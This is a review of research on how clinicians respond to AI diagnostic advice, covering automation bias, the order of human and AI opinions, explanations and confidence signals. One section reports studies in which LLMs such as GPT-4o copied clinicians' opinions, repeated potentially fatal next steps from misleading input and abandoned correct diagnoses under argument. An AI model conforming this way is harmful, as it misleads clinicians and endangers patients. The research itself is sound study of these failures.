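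The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, this harmed the "low sensitivity" patients. Physicians left about 13 of the 30 untreated, and an average of six or seven of those 13 did not recover but would have with the drug. In the second, physicians judged a useless drug to be fairly effective. Vinas and colleagues also tested, in the first experiment only, whether physicians followed the labels more closely if they thought the AI more reliable or had a more positive attitude to AI. They found no measurable difference.

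When physicians followed the labels, they also produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the "low sensitivity" patients recovered, because physicians had treated more of the former. A physician who compared the groups' overall recovery would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the physician would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group. In the second experiment, recovery was the same in both groups, but physicians saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug and only about 8 "low sensitivity" ones. Vinas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overestimated a treatment's effect when treatment and recovery were both common.

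The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered in both. This suggests that the physicians may have rated the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without comparing them with untreated patients.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was untested. The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it looks. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone could easily make the two recovery rates differ by 25 points, so a careful statistician could not have ruled out a modest real difference in sensitivity.

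The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to defend. In the second experiment, a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at the same rate on average. If the drug had been as effective as the physicians claimed, the rates would have differed by around 50 points, a gap hard to miss in a simple tally. Clinicians in practice know more about each patient, but they rarely see sixty outcomes in a row, each within seconds of the decision.

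### Poor advice from a real model

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes a real system makes. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used poor advice that a model had produced. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them.

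The researchers first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treating doctors' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The researchers then wrote six complex vignettes from real cases and gave them to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician answered four to six vignettes, one of which was chosen at random to be shown without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

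Each physician was randomly assigned to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

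Unlike the mammography experiment, this one allows a comparison with no advice, and the AI's often poor advice did no clear harm. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did 9 points better than those without advice, although the model's recommendation was optimal only about a third of the time. After correction for multiple comparisons, that gain could be due to chance. The only clear difference between the advice formats was that a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid.

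Physicians shown a single recommendation chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests some overreliance. But physicians given poor advice also chose neighbouring plans more often than unaided physicians did (38.8% of decisions against 25.5%). A neighbouring plan matched the recommendation on either fluids or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. When the advice was good, physicians chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% against 48.7%).

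Sivaraman and colleagues use the term "advice adaptation" for following part of a recommendation and changing the rest. A typical physician kept the recommended amount of fluid and changed the vasopressors. When the advice was poor, plans close to it were optimal far more often than plans further away, so a partial correction could lead to a good decision. In written comments, seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, said that the advice had made them think harder about the case. One reported feeling "like someone else was watching over me".

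The evidence for adaptation is suggestive. The move towards neighbouring plans under poor advice could alone be due to chance, although it differed clearly from the move away from them under good advice. Physicians also chose whether to take a neighbouring plan, and those who did may have been better at treating sepsis. Even so, the result shows a problem with counting only whether clinicians accept or reject advice. A physician who improves a bad recommendation is counted as rejecting it, even if it helped.

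The less prescriptive formats left physicians more choice but did not protect them any better from wrong advice. Physicians shown options to consider chose a listed plan in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice, and were about as likely to do so when the list was poor. When the software's list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, physicians chose a listed plan in 4.1% of decisions, down from 15.5%. Several physicians found conflicting options confusing. These lists differ from Miller's evaluative AI, in which the clinician chooses what to examine, but the results are a reason not to assume that software misleads people less when it gives several answers.

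### Is automation the problem, or bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information misleads people whatever its source, so these effects may not be specific to automation. A mislabelled blood sample or a confident but mistaken colleague can also turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. If physicians do worse after wrong AI advice, that shows only that the advice influenced them. To show that automation was responsible, researchers would need to give other physicians the same advice, attribute it to a human, and find that it did less harm.

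None of the experiments by Dratsch, Qazi or Vinas made that comparison, but an earlier pair by Vinas and colleagues indirectly supports the objection. Internet volunteers did the same task, but the researchers did not present the classification as an AI's. These volunteers also followed the labels and failed to learn from the outcomes. This is not a clean test, because the participants also differed, but the effect evidently can occur without any mention of AI.

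Studies that change only the stated source of the advice provide more direct evidence. The experiment Sánchez cites, which attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or an expert, supports the objection. A randomised study of internal medicine faculty, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), suggests the same. Physicians rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whoever they thought had written them.

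Equal rates of adoption are consistent with the objection but do not prove it. Suppose a fifth of the advice is bad. Physicians might accept 85% of the good recommendations and 60% of the bad ones when they are labeled as a specialist's, but 80% of both when they are labeled as an AI's. The overall adoption rate would be 80% under either label, but the AI's mistakes would do more damage. A decisive experiment would vary both the label and the correctness of the advice, and would include a group of physicians who receive no advice.

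The objection also fits errors of commission better than errors of omission. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis has received bad information, which could have come from anyone. The radiologists who looked less at unflagged cancers had not been told anything false about a particular spot. They seem to have relaxed their search because the AI was also searching. A colleague who read the images first might have the same effect, but a study that changes only the name on a written recommendation would not reveal it.

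Whether automation bias is a distinct phenomenon matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If physicians treat an AI like any other consultant, warnings specifically about AI may achieve little, and habits that protect against a colleague's mistakes, such as forming one's own opinion first, deserve more attention. The errors are just as harmful either way, and a flaw in a widely used model can reach thousands of clinicians in a day, while a mistaken consultant misleads only the few doctors who ask him.

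### Would rarer errors mislead clinicians as often?

The AI's error rates in these experiments were far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set and for half of the vignettes in the group that received flawed advice in Qazi's study, and about two-thirds of the sepsis recommendations were not optimal. Rarer errors would do less harm on average, but it is less clear whether each one would mislead clinicians as often.

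Clinicians could be misled by a larger share of wrong suggestions when the AI errs less often than it did in these experiments. Radiologists in the mammography experiment met a wrong suggestion about every third or fourth image. With an error rate of 2%, they would have to read about 600 mammograms to meet 12 errors, and a long run of good suggestions would give them little reason to check the next one. But the physicians in Vinas's experiments continued to believe a meaningless label through 60 patients with immediate feedback. If frequent errors do so little to make physicians wary, rarer errors may not make them much less wary, and the rates from these experiments would apply reasonably well to more accurate AI.

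In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians assessed ear images 1,300 times, giving an answer before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments and then accepted its answer in 395 of them; the AI was correct in 379 of those. Because the AI was usually right when they disagreed, the published counts imply only 41 to 46 assessments in which the clinician was initially right and the AI wrong. In 13 of these, or roughly 30%, the clinician ended up with a wrong answer. That rate is between the 14% for heart tracings and the 36% for bowel lesions in Campagner and colleagues' reanalysis.

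Clinicians gave up a right answer fairly often when the AI contradicted it, but this happened in only 1% of all assessments. Blaming the AI for all 46 changes from a right answer to a wrong one would overstate the harm, because in 33 of them the AI had agreed with the clinician's original, correct diagnosis. Those clinicians may have been inconsistent on a second look, and without a control group it is impossible to say how many of the other 13 changes had the same cause.

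Experience also affected how often clinicians accepted AI recommendations they disagreed with. Professors of ear medicine accepted 66%, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When the professors rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases, so their lower acceptance rate does not necessarily reflect better judgement.

The kind of error also changes as models improve. An experimenter can plant a mistake in a textbook case of myasthenia gravis, where a careful physician knows enough to reject it, but a strong model seldom fails on such a case. More of its errors will come in cases like the sepsis vignettes, where unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment less than half the time. In such cases, fewer clinicians would have been right without the advice, so wrong advice has less opportunity to change a correct decision, but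 clinicians are also less able to recognise that it is wrong.

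## Who gives an opinion first: experiments on the order of clinician and AI

Asking for the clinician's opinion first seems an easy way to guard against wrong AI suggestions, since it changes only the order of the screens. However, it shares the drawbacks of a critiquing system, because the clinician may defend her first answer and the AI's suggestion may shift towards it.

Nor does going first shield a clinician from the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. The researchers measured how far they moved:

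weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, which the paper describes as moderate anchoring. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because if a person and an AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either one.

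### Two analyses and a comparison

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with a version of GPT-4 that they had set up for collaboration. They did not retrain the model, but gave it a long set of standing instructions. The clinician-first workflow has four steps:

1. The physician works through the case with conventional resources and records three possible diagnoses, a final one and up to three next steps, in the structured-reflection format described earlier.
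2. The physician pastes the case and these answers into the chat. The AI returns its own analysis, with five diagnoses ranked by likelihood and seven next steps.
3. The AI combines the two analyses in a table, which shows whether the clinician, the AI or both proposed each diagnosis and gives a short critique of it.
4. The AI invites discussion, and the physician then revises the original answers or keeps them.

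In the AI-first workflow, the physician pastes in only the case, reads the AI's analysis and then writes the answers. The comparison table is optional.

The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents and nearly all in internal medicine. It used the same six vignettes and 19-point rubric as Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial of plain access to GPT-4. In one-hour sessions, 27 physicians completed 108 cases AI-first and 43 completed 146 cases clinician-first.

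The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the clinician-first group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources alone. After adjustment, the gains over conventional resources were 9.9 percentage points for AI-first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points for clinician-first (4.0 to 9.6). The 3.0-point difference between the two groups, in favour of AI-first, could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it cannot rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

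The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. These parts carry only 4 of the rubric's 19 points, so the advantage is about a third of a rubric point per case.

The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the interval suggests. The comparison was one of several secondary ones, and the test treated every case as independent, although each physician answered three or four. If scores from the same physician are as closely correlated as Goh and colleagues expected when planning their own trial, the p-value rises from 0.026 to between about 0.04 and 0.06. Everett and colleagues also randomised whole sessions of up to five physicians rather than individuals, and their analysis does not account for that.

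If the advantage is real, it may be because AI-first physicians copied the AI more often. The AI was more accurate than unaided physicians on these vignettes, so anything that made them follow it more often would tend to raise their scores. With a weak model, the same order could do harm. Suppose that seeing the AI's answer first makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it when it differs from their own, whether or not it is right. In the earlier worked example of switching rates, this would add 1 point to the uplift from the accurate AI and subtract 2 points from the result with the poor one.

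### Where the 75% comes from

The trial had no separate group working with conventional resources. The 75% is the clinician-first group's average score on their first answers, before they saw the AI's output. The clinician-first gain is therefore a before-and-after difference, and some of it may come from the physicians having extra time and reconsidering their answers.

A second look is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, given how the scores changed. In the clinician-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eight of the rises were from zero to the full four points, while 11 of the 12 falls were of a single point. These physicians gained 102 points on those decisions and lost 13. The net gain of 89 points is nearly half of their total improvement on the rubric, though the decisions carry only about a fifth of the marks, so the AI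 evidently did more than help physicians write fuller answers.

The comparison between 85% and 75% is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned different physicians to each group. But the clinician-first group had watched a demonstration of the workflow and knew that AI help was coming, so some of those physicians may have put less effort into their first answers. That would make the AI look more useful than it was. The control group described earlier, invited to revise without AI, would have addressed both problems.

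The paper also reports the AI's score in several ways, which makes it hard to tell how close the physicians came to the AI alone. The results section gives an average of 87%, the discussion gives a median of 89.5%, and the abstract gives 90%, apparently the same median rounded up. The discussion also mentions 92%, but that is the AI's median in the 2024 trial. The fairest comparison is with 87%, because the physicians' scores are also averages. Measured against 87%, the clinician-first workflow closed about 57% of the gap between the physicians' first answers and the AI, and the AI-first workflow closed about 82%.

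The AI's score comes from only 30 answers, five for each vignette. The graders also counted just the first three of the seven next steps it suggested, although nobody had asked it to rank them, so the score may leave out some of its best suggestions.

### Was it the interface?

Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to tailoring the model for collaboration. They note that physicians gained far more from using the AI than in the 2024 trial, although unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials and the AI alone did no better this time.

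However, participants were not randomised between the two trials, and the trials differed in more than the interface. Everett and colleagues report that 32% of participants in the 2024 trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in their own. Their facilitator also showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the chat, while physicians in the 2024 trial had no training in prompting. Chance may also have contributed to the difference in results. With the two trials' margins of error combined, the clinician-first workflow's advantage over plain access is between −2 and 11 points, and the AI-first workflow's is between about 0 and 16.

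Even if the new system was better overall, the trial gives little evidence that its most distinctive parts, the comparison table and the open dialogue, helped. The AI failed to display the table in 10% of clinician-first cases, and the AI-first group could do without it. A third of the clinician-first physicians (14 of 43) never used the dialogue, yet all 14 changed something in their answers after reading the AI's analysis. The AI-first group did at least as well with a tool close to an ordinary recommender with good instructions. Testing the full system against the same model with only a standard prompt would show what the table and the dialogue add. The trial also lasted only one session, so it measured only what Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect, and the better order may be different after a year of use.

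### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The facilitator noticed in the transcripts that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just typed. The model had standing instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. But an LLM generates each word from all the text in the conversation, and the physician's answers remained in that text despite the instructions.

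To check, the researchers compared 29 AI analyses from each workflow, covering two of the six vignettes. The model produced the AI-first analyses without seeing a clinician's opinion, so they show how much overlap to expect by coincidence. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of the clinician-first cases and 3% of the AI-first ones. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

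Such copying wastes much of the second opinion. The AI offers five diagnoses, and if three of them are the physician's own, at most two can be ones she has not considered. Those three then appear in the comparison table as diagnoses made by both the physician and the AI, which looks like agreement between two independent judges.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, by several of the same researchers, examines the effect on a larger scale. In one part, they gave GPT-4o the vignettes from the trial with and without the answers physicians had submitted. At least three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 8% of simulations without those answers and 79% with them.

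The main part used 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed a case alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then with a misleading version of that list. For the misleading version, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest. They ran each condition 20 times per case, always with the standing instructions from Everett's trial.

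Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis in all 21 model configurations, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain is repetition, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the loss was clear in 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without a reasoning stage, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

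The models also repeated dangerous proposals. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. Of the steps they thought could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in the 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. A model might propose some of these steps without having seen them, so the increase after exposure is a better measure of copying. GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps increased by 34 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most.

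How much a physician can learn by arguing with an AI about a diagnosis depends on the model. The researchers simulated such arguments by pressing models that had chosen the wrong diagnosis to accept the right one, and models that had chosen the right diagnosis to accept a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in 100% of the first kind of exchange and 97% of the second. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.03, so a switch by GPT-4o is almost worthless as evidence that the physician is right. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting changed its diagnosis in 26% and 6%, a ratio of about 4. If the physician and the model had been equally likely to be right before the argument, a switch by GPT-5 would raise the physician's probability of being right to about 81%, and a switch by GPT-4o would raise it to 51%. However, GPT-5 also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments.

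These were polished arguments about difficult published cases, some of which the models may have seen in training. The simulations also did not test whether a clinician would have acted on the AI's answer.

### Keeping the AI's first analysis independent

The surest way to keep the model from conforming to the clinician's opinion is to withhold that opinion until the model has finished its own analysis. The simulation study recommends asking for the AI's differential before entering any human reasoning, at least with models that conform easily. Software could send the case to the model and hide the result until the physician has committed to an answer. The two opinions would then be independent, and the model could compare them in a separate request.

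Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and clinicians' opinions could still influence the AI under it. The comparison step still shows the clinician's reasoning to the model, and according to the simulation study, anchoring can return whenever software combines the two opinions. The interface should therefore keep the AI's original list on the screen, unedited, beside the comparison. If the physician types the case summary and leaves out the breathless woman's knee operation, the physician's view of the case has already shaped the AI's. Having the AI read the hospital record directly would help with missing facts, but records are full of earlier clinicians' opinions, such as the ambulance crew's "probably heart failure".

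Weaker measures can help when the model has already seen somebody's opinion. In the three models the researchers tested, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input, and kept the benefit of expert input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. Another method is to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal proposals that reached the output from 32% to 5%, while keeping about 73% of the experts' helpful ones, but it requires paying for 20 analyses of every case.

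### Serial and concurrent use in rare diseases

A study of rare hormonal diseases complicates the idea that clinicians follow an AI more when they see its output first. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, which combines a medical LLM with a search of published research. Physicians diagnosed 82 real cases, giving one main diagnosis and three alternatives for each. In serial use, they made their own diagnosis before seeing PULSE's output and could then revise it. In concurrent use, they received the output together with the case.

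The table gives the range across physicians in each group. The correlation compares which cases the physician and PULSE got right, and a value of 1 would mean they got exactly the same cases right.

| Physicians | Workflow | Main diagnosis correct | Correlation with PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five junior specialists | Serial | 47.6–56.1% | 0.72–0.88 |
| Three other junior specialists | Concurrent | 45.1–59.8% | 0.29–0.60 |
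| Three residents | Concurrent | 48.8–62.2% | 0.39–0.75 |

PULSE alone was right in 57.3% of cases. Unaided junior specialists averaged 34.6% and unaided residents 23.4%, so both workflows seem to have helped a great deal. Neither workflow was clearly more accurate than the other. As in Everett's trial, the order affected accuracy less than whether clinicians had the AI.

Surprisingly, physicians who committed to a diagnosis first ended up with answers that correlated much more closely with the AI's than those of physicians who saw its output from the beginning. Huang and colleagues suggest that concurrent users treated PULSE as one more source of information, while seeing it after finishing a diagnosis pulled physicians towards its answer. The task itself may also explain the difference, because serial users had to reconsider a case with the AI's answer in front of them, which draws attention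 to every disagreement, whereas concurrent users could skim the output and carry on.

The concurrent users' greater independence did not mean better judgement. Individual users were right and PULSE wrong in 4% to 17% of cases, but they were wrong and PULSE right in 7% to 24%. The comparison also rests on 11 physicians in separate groups, and the concurrent users did not diagnose the cases unaided first, so personal differences could account for much of the contrast. It is still a reason to doubt that a clinician-first workflow, by itself, keeps clinicians from following the AI.

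### Blame and trust

The order of opinions also affects how other people judge a decision that goes wrong. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 people to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit. In the case, a 50-year-old with a possible stroke has a brain scan to check for bleeding before treatment with t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

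A randomly chosen half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that he had interpreted it first without the AI and then with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. In the first group, 106 of 142 (74.7%) decided that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second, a difference of about 22 percentage points with a margin of error of 11. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the 52.9% is close to what the team had found for a radiologist who used no AI.

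The experiment did not examine the jurors' reasons. They may have valued an independent first reading, or they may have thought that a radiologist who looks twice is more careful. Testing a case in which the radiologist reads the scan twice, with the AI's result in view both times, would distinguish these explanations. The participants answered individually online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation. The AI in the story was right, and nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

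Fear of blame could itself change how clinicians treat AI advice. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. Patients then face unnecessary follow-up tests and anxiety. If a recorded first reading makes disagreement less risky, it could reduce overreliance even where it doesn't help the radiologist read the image more accurately.

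Patients may prefer the same order. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine being patients at eye clinics. In the second of two experiments, with 570 people, some participants were told that the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together. They trusted decisions less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the images. This difference disappeared when the physician had assessed the images alone first. The timing had no clear effect on whether participants said they would follow the physician's advice.

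## Explanations, confidence signals and forced pauses

Besides changing the order of opinions, designers have tried supplementing the advice with features such as an explanation, a signal of how far to trust it, or a step that makes the clinician think before reading it. They hope these features will help clinicians tell good advice from bad, but a feature can raise accuracy without doing that.

To tell whether an explanation improves clinicians' judgement or only makes them more compliant, researchers must report results for right and wrong advice separately. Suppose clinicians accept 80% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If an explanation changes these rates to 90% and 30%, the clinicians' judgement has improved. If it changes the rates to 90% and 50%, the clinicians have only become more compliant, but their average accuracy will still rise if the AI is usually right.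 *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper. In such a study, anything that makes people agree more with the AI will appear to make them more accurate.

### Checking an answer and solving the case

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. In the paper's main example, an AI claims that a maze has a route to the exit. Given only that claim, a person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The drawing is useful for this check even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer.

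The saving is easy to calculate when a check is conclusive. Let s be the time needed to solve a case, c the time needed to check the AI's answer, and p the probability that the answer is right. Someone who checks every answer, and solves only the cases that fail, spends on average:

average time = c + (1 − p) × s

Checking the AI's answer saves time on average only if c is less than p × s, where c is the time the check takes, p is the probability that the AI is right, and s is the time the clinician needs to solve the case alone. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a case takes ten minutes to solve, the check must take less than eight minutes.

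Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers conclusively. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations always let her tell whether it is right, she accepts its answers for that 10% of images and classifies the other 90% herself, which raises her accuracy to 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

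Few diagnoses can be checked that way. An AI that suggests embolism for the breathless woman might cite her knee operation, clear lungs and normal X-ray. The physician can confirm all three facts in a minute, but they only make a clot more likely, and he needs the CT scan to confirm it or rule it out. This kind of explanation helps him catch an invented fact, such as the muscle test in the altered advice about myasthenia gravis. It helps much less with a wrong conclusion drawn from true facts, which Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong".

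A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer. The physician may then reject good advice, and even if he doesn't, he has to work through the case himself, so the explanation saves him no effort. In the maze, a line that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route fails, but another route may exist. Likewise, a flaw in the AI's argument for a clot does not rule out a clot.

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments with explanations. In 21 of them, people with the AI did not beat the better of the two alone. In the other eight they did. Five of these, including mazes and trivia questions, were the only tasks in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the remaining three, the combination also did best when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when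 the results were already known, and only one of the 29 tasks, the treatment of sepsis, was clinical. Their claim also concerns complementarity, so an explanation that doesn't allow verification could still produce uplift.

### Shaded images and written reasoning

In an early clinical test, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) used image classifiers rather than LLMs. They asked hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, the clinicians worked in 13 American states and each saw nine vignettes. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see them without.

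A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4% over their unaided baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and the explanations did not reduce the harm. Image-based explanations typically shade the regions that most influenced the model. Shading over the chest looks reasonable for all three diagnoses, so it probably did little to help clinicians tell a biased prediction from a sound one.

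Shading may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a shaded map as well, and the last increase could easily be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, with 118 participants, one type of explanation scored clearly higher than the others on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts.

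Written reasoning gives a clinician more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. The radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text. A control group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: an answer with at most a brief comment or a paraphrase of the case; a list of five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification; or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis (chain-of-thought). The list and the step-by-step reasoning were each around 200 words long.

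The table shows how accurate GPT-4 was in each format, how much the radiologists gained over the control group, and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice.

| | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain, in points | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
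| Followed a right diagnosis with a flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only its answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those shown the list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians judge whether to follow the AI. The comparison with the list supports this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when those diagnoses were at the top of a list. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop looking for a sixth.

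The comparison with diagnoses given without reasoning does not support the study's conclusion. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% when it gave none, so the reasoning did not help them reject bad advice. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was flawed than when it was sound. If they had judged the advice by its reasoning, the flaws should have put some of them off. They may instead have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan.

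Part of the 7.2-point gain arose because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of the 20 cases) than when it gave a bare answer (15). Since radiologists followed about nine in ten right diagnoses, that one extra case could account for up to 4.5 points. After adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a radiologist answering correctly were still about 1.7 times as high with the reasoning as with the bare answer (1.1 to 2.5). But step-by-step reasoning brought no significant gain in cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that restricting the analysis to these cases removes the ones where the AI's help mattered most.

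The rates for wrong advice are also uncertain because they come from only four to seven cases per format. The cases differed between formats, so some of the list's wrong diagnoses may have been more plausible. Some radiologists would probably have made the same mistakes unaided.

These details bring the results of Spitzer and colleagues closer to Jabbour's than the headline findings suggest. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Spitzer and colleagues found that explanations raised average accuracy with an AI that was usually right, but protected against its errors no better than a bare answer did. The remaining difference could come from the explanations or from the people reading them. A radiologist can check a written description of a lesion against the scan, but shading contains no statement to check. Radiologists are also more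 likely than general hospital clinicians to have the knowledge needed to check such a description.

The radiology result is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory. The reasoning made the radiologists more accurate, but there was no complementarity, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of them. The radiologists found the three explanation formats about equally helpful, so asking clinicians which one they prefer would not have identified the format that led to the most accurate decisions.

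### Warning lights

A confidence signal gives clinicians a reason to rely on some recommendations more than others. Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could know at the time. If an AI is right far more often than a clinician, it is sensible for her to follow it, even in a case where it later proves wrong. To do better than always following it, she needs information about the specific case. For example, a photographer who knows that automatic exposure fails in snow can override it there and trust it elsewhere.

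In a preprint posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a signal. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the team's earlier trial, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw the model's accuracy on a medical benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on a reasoning rubric (1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points, so the signals might undo about half of such a loss, although the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

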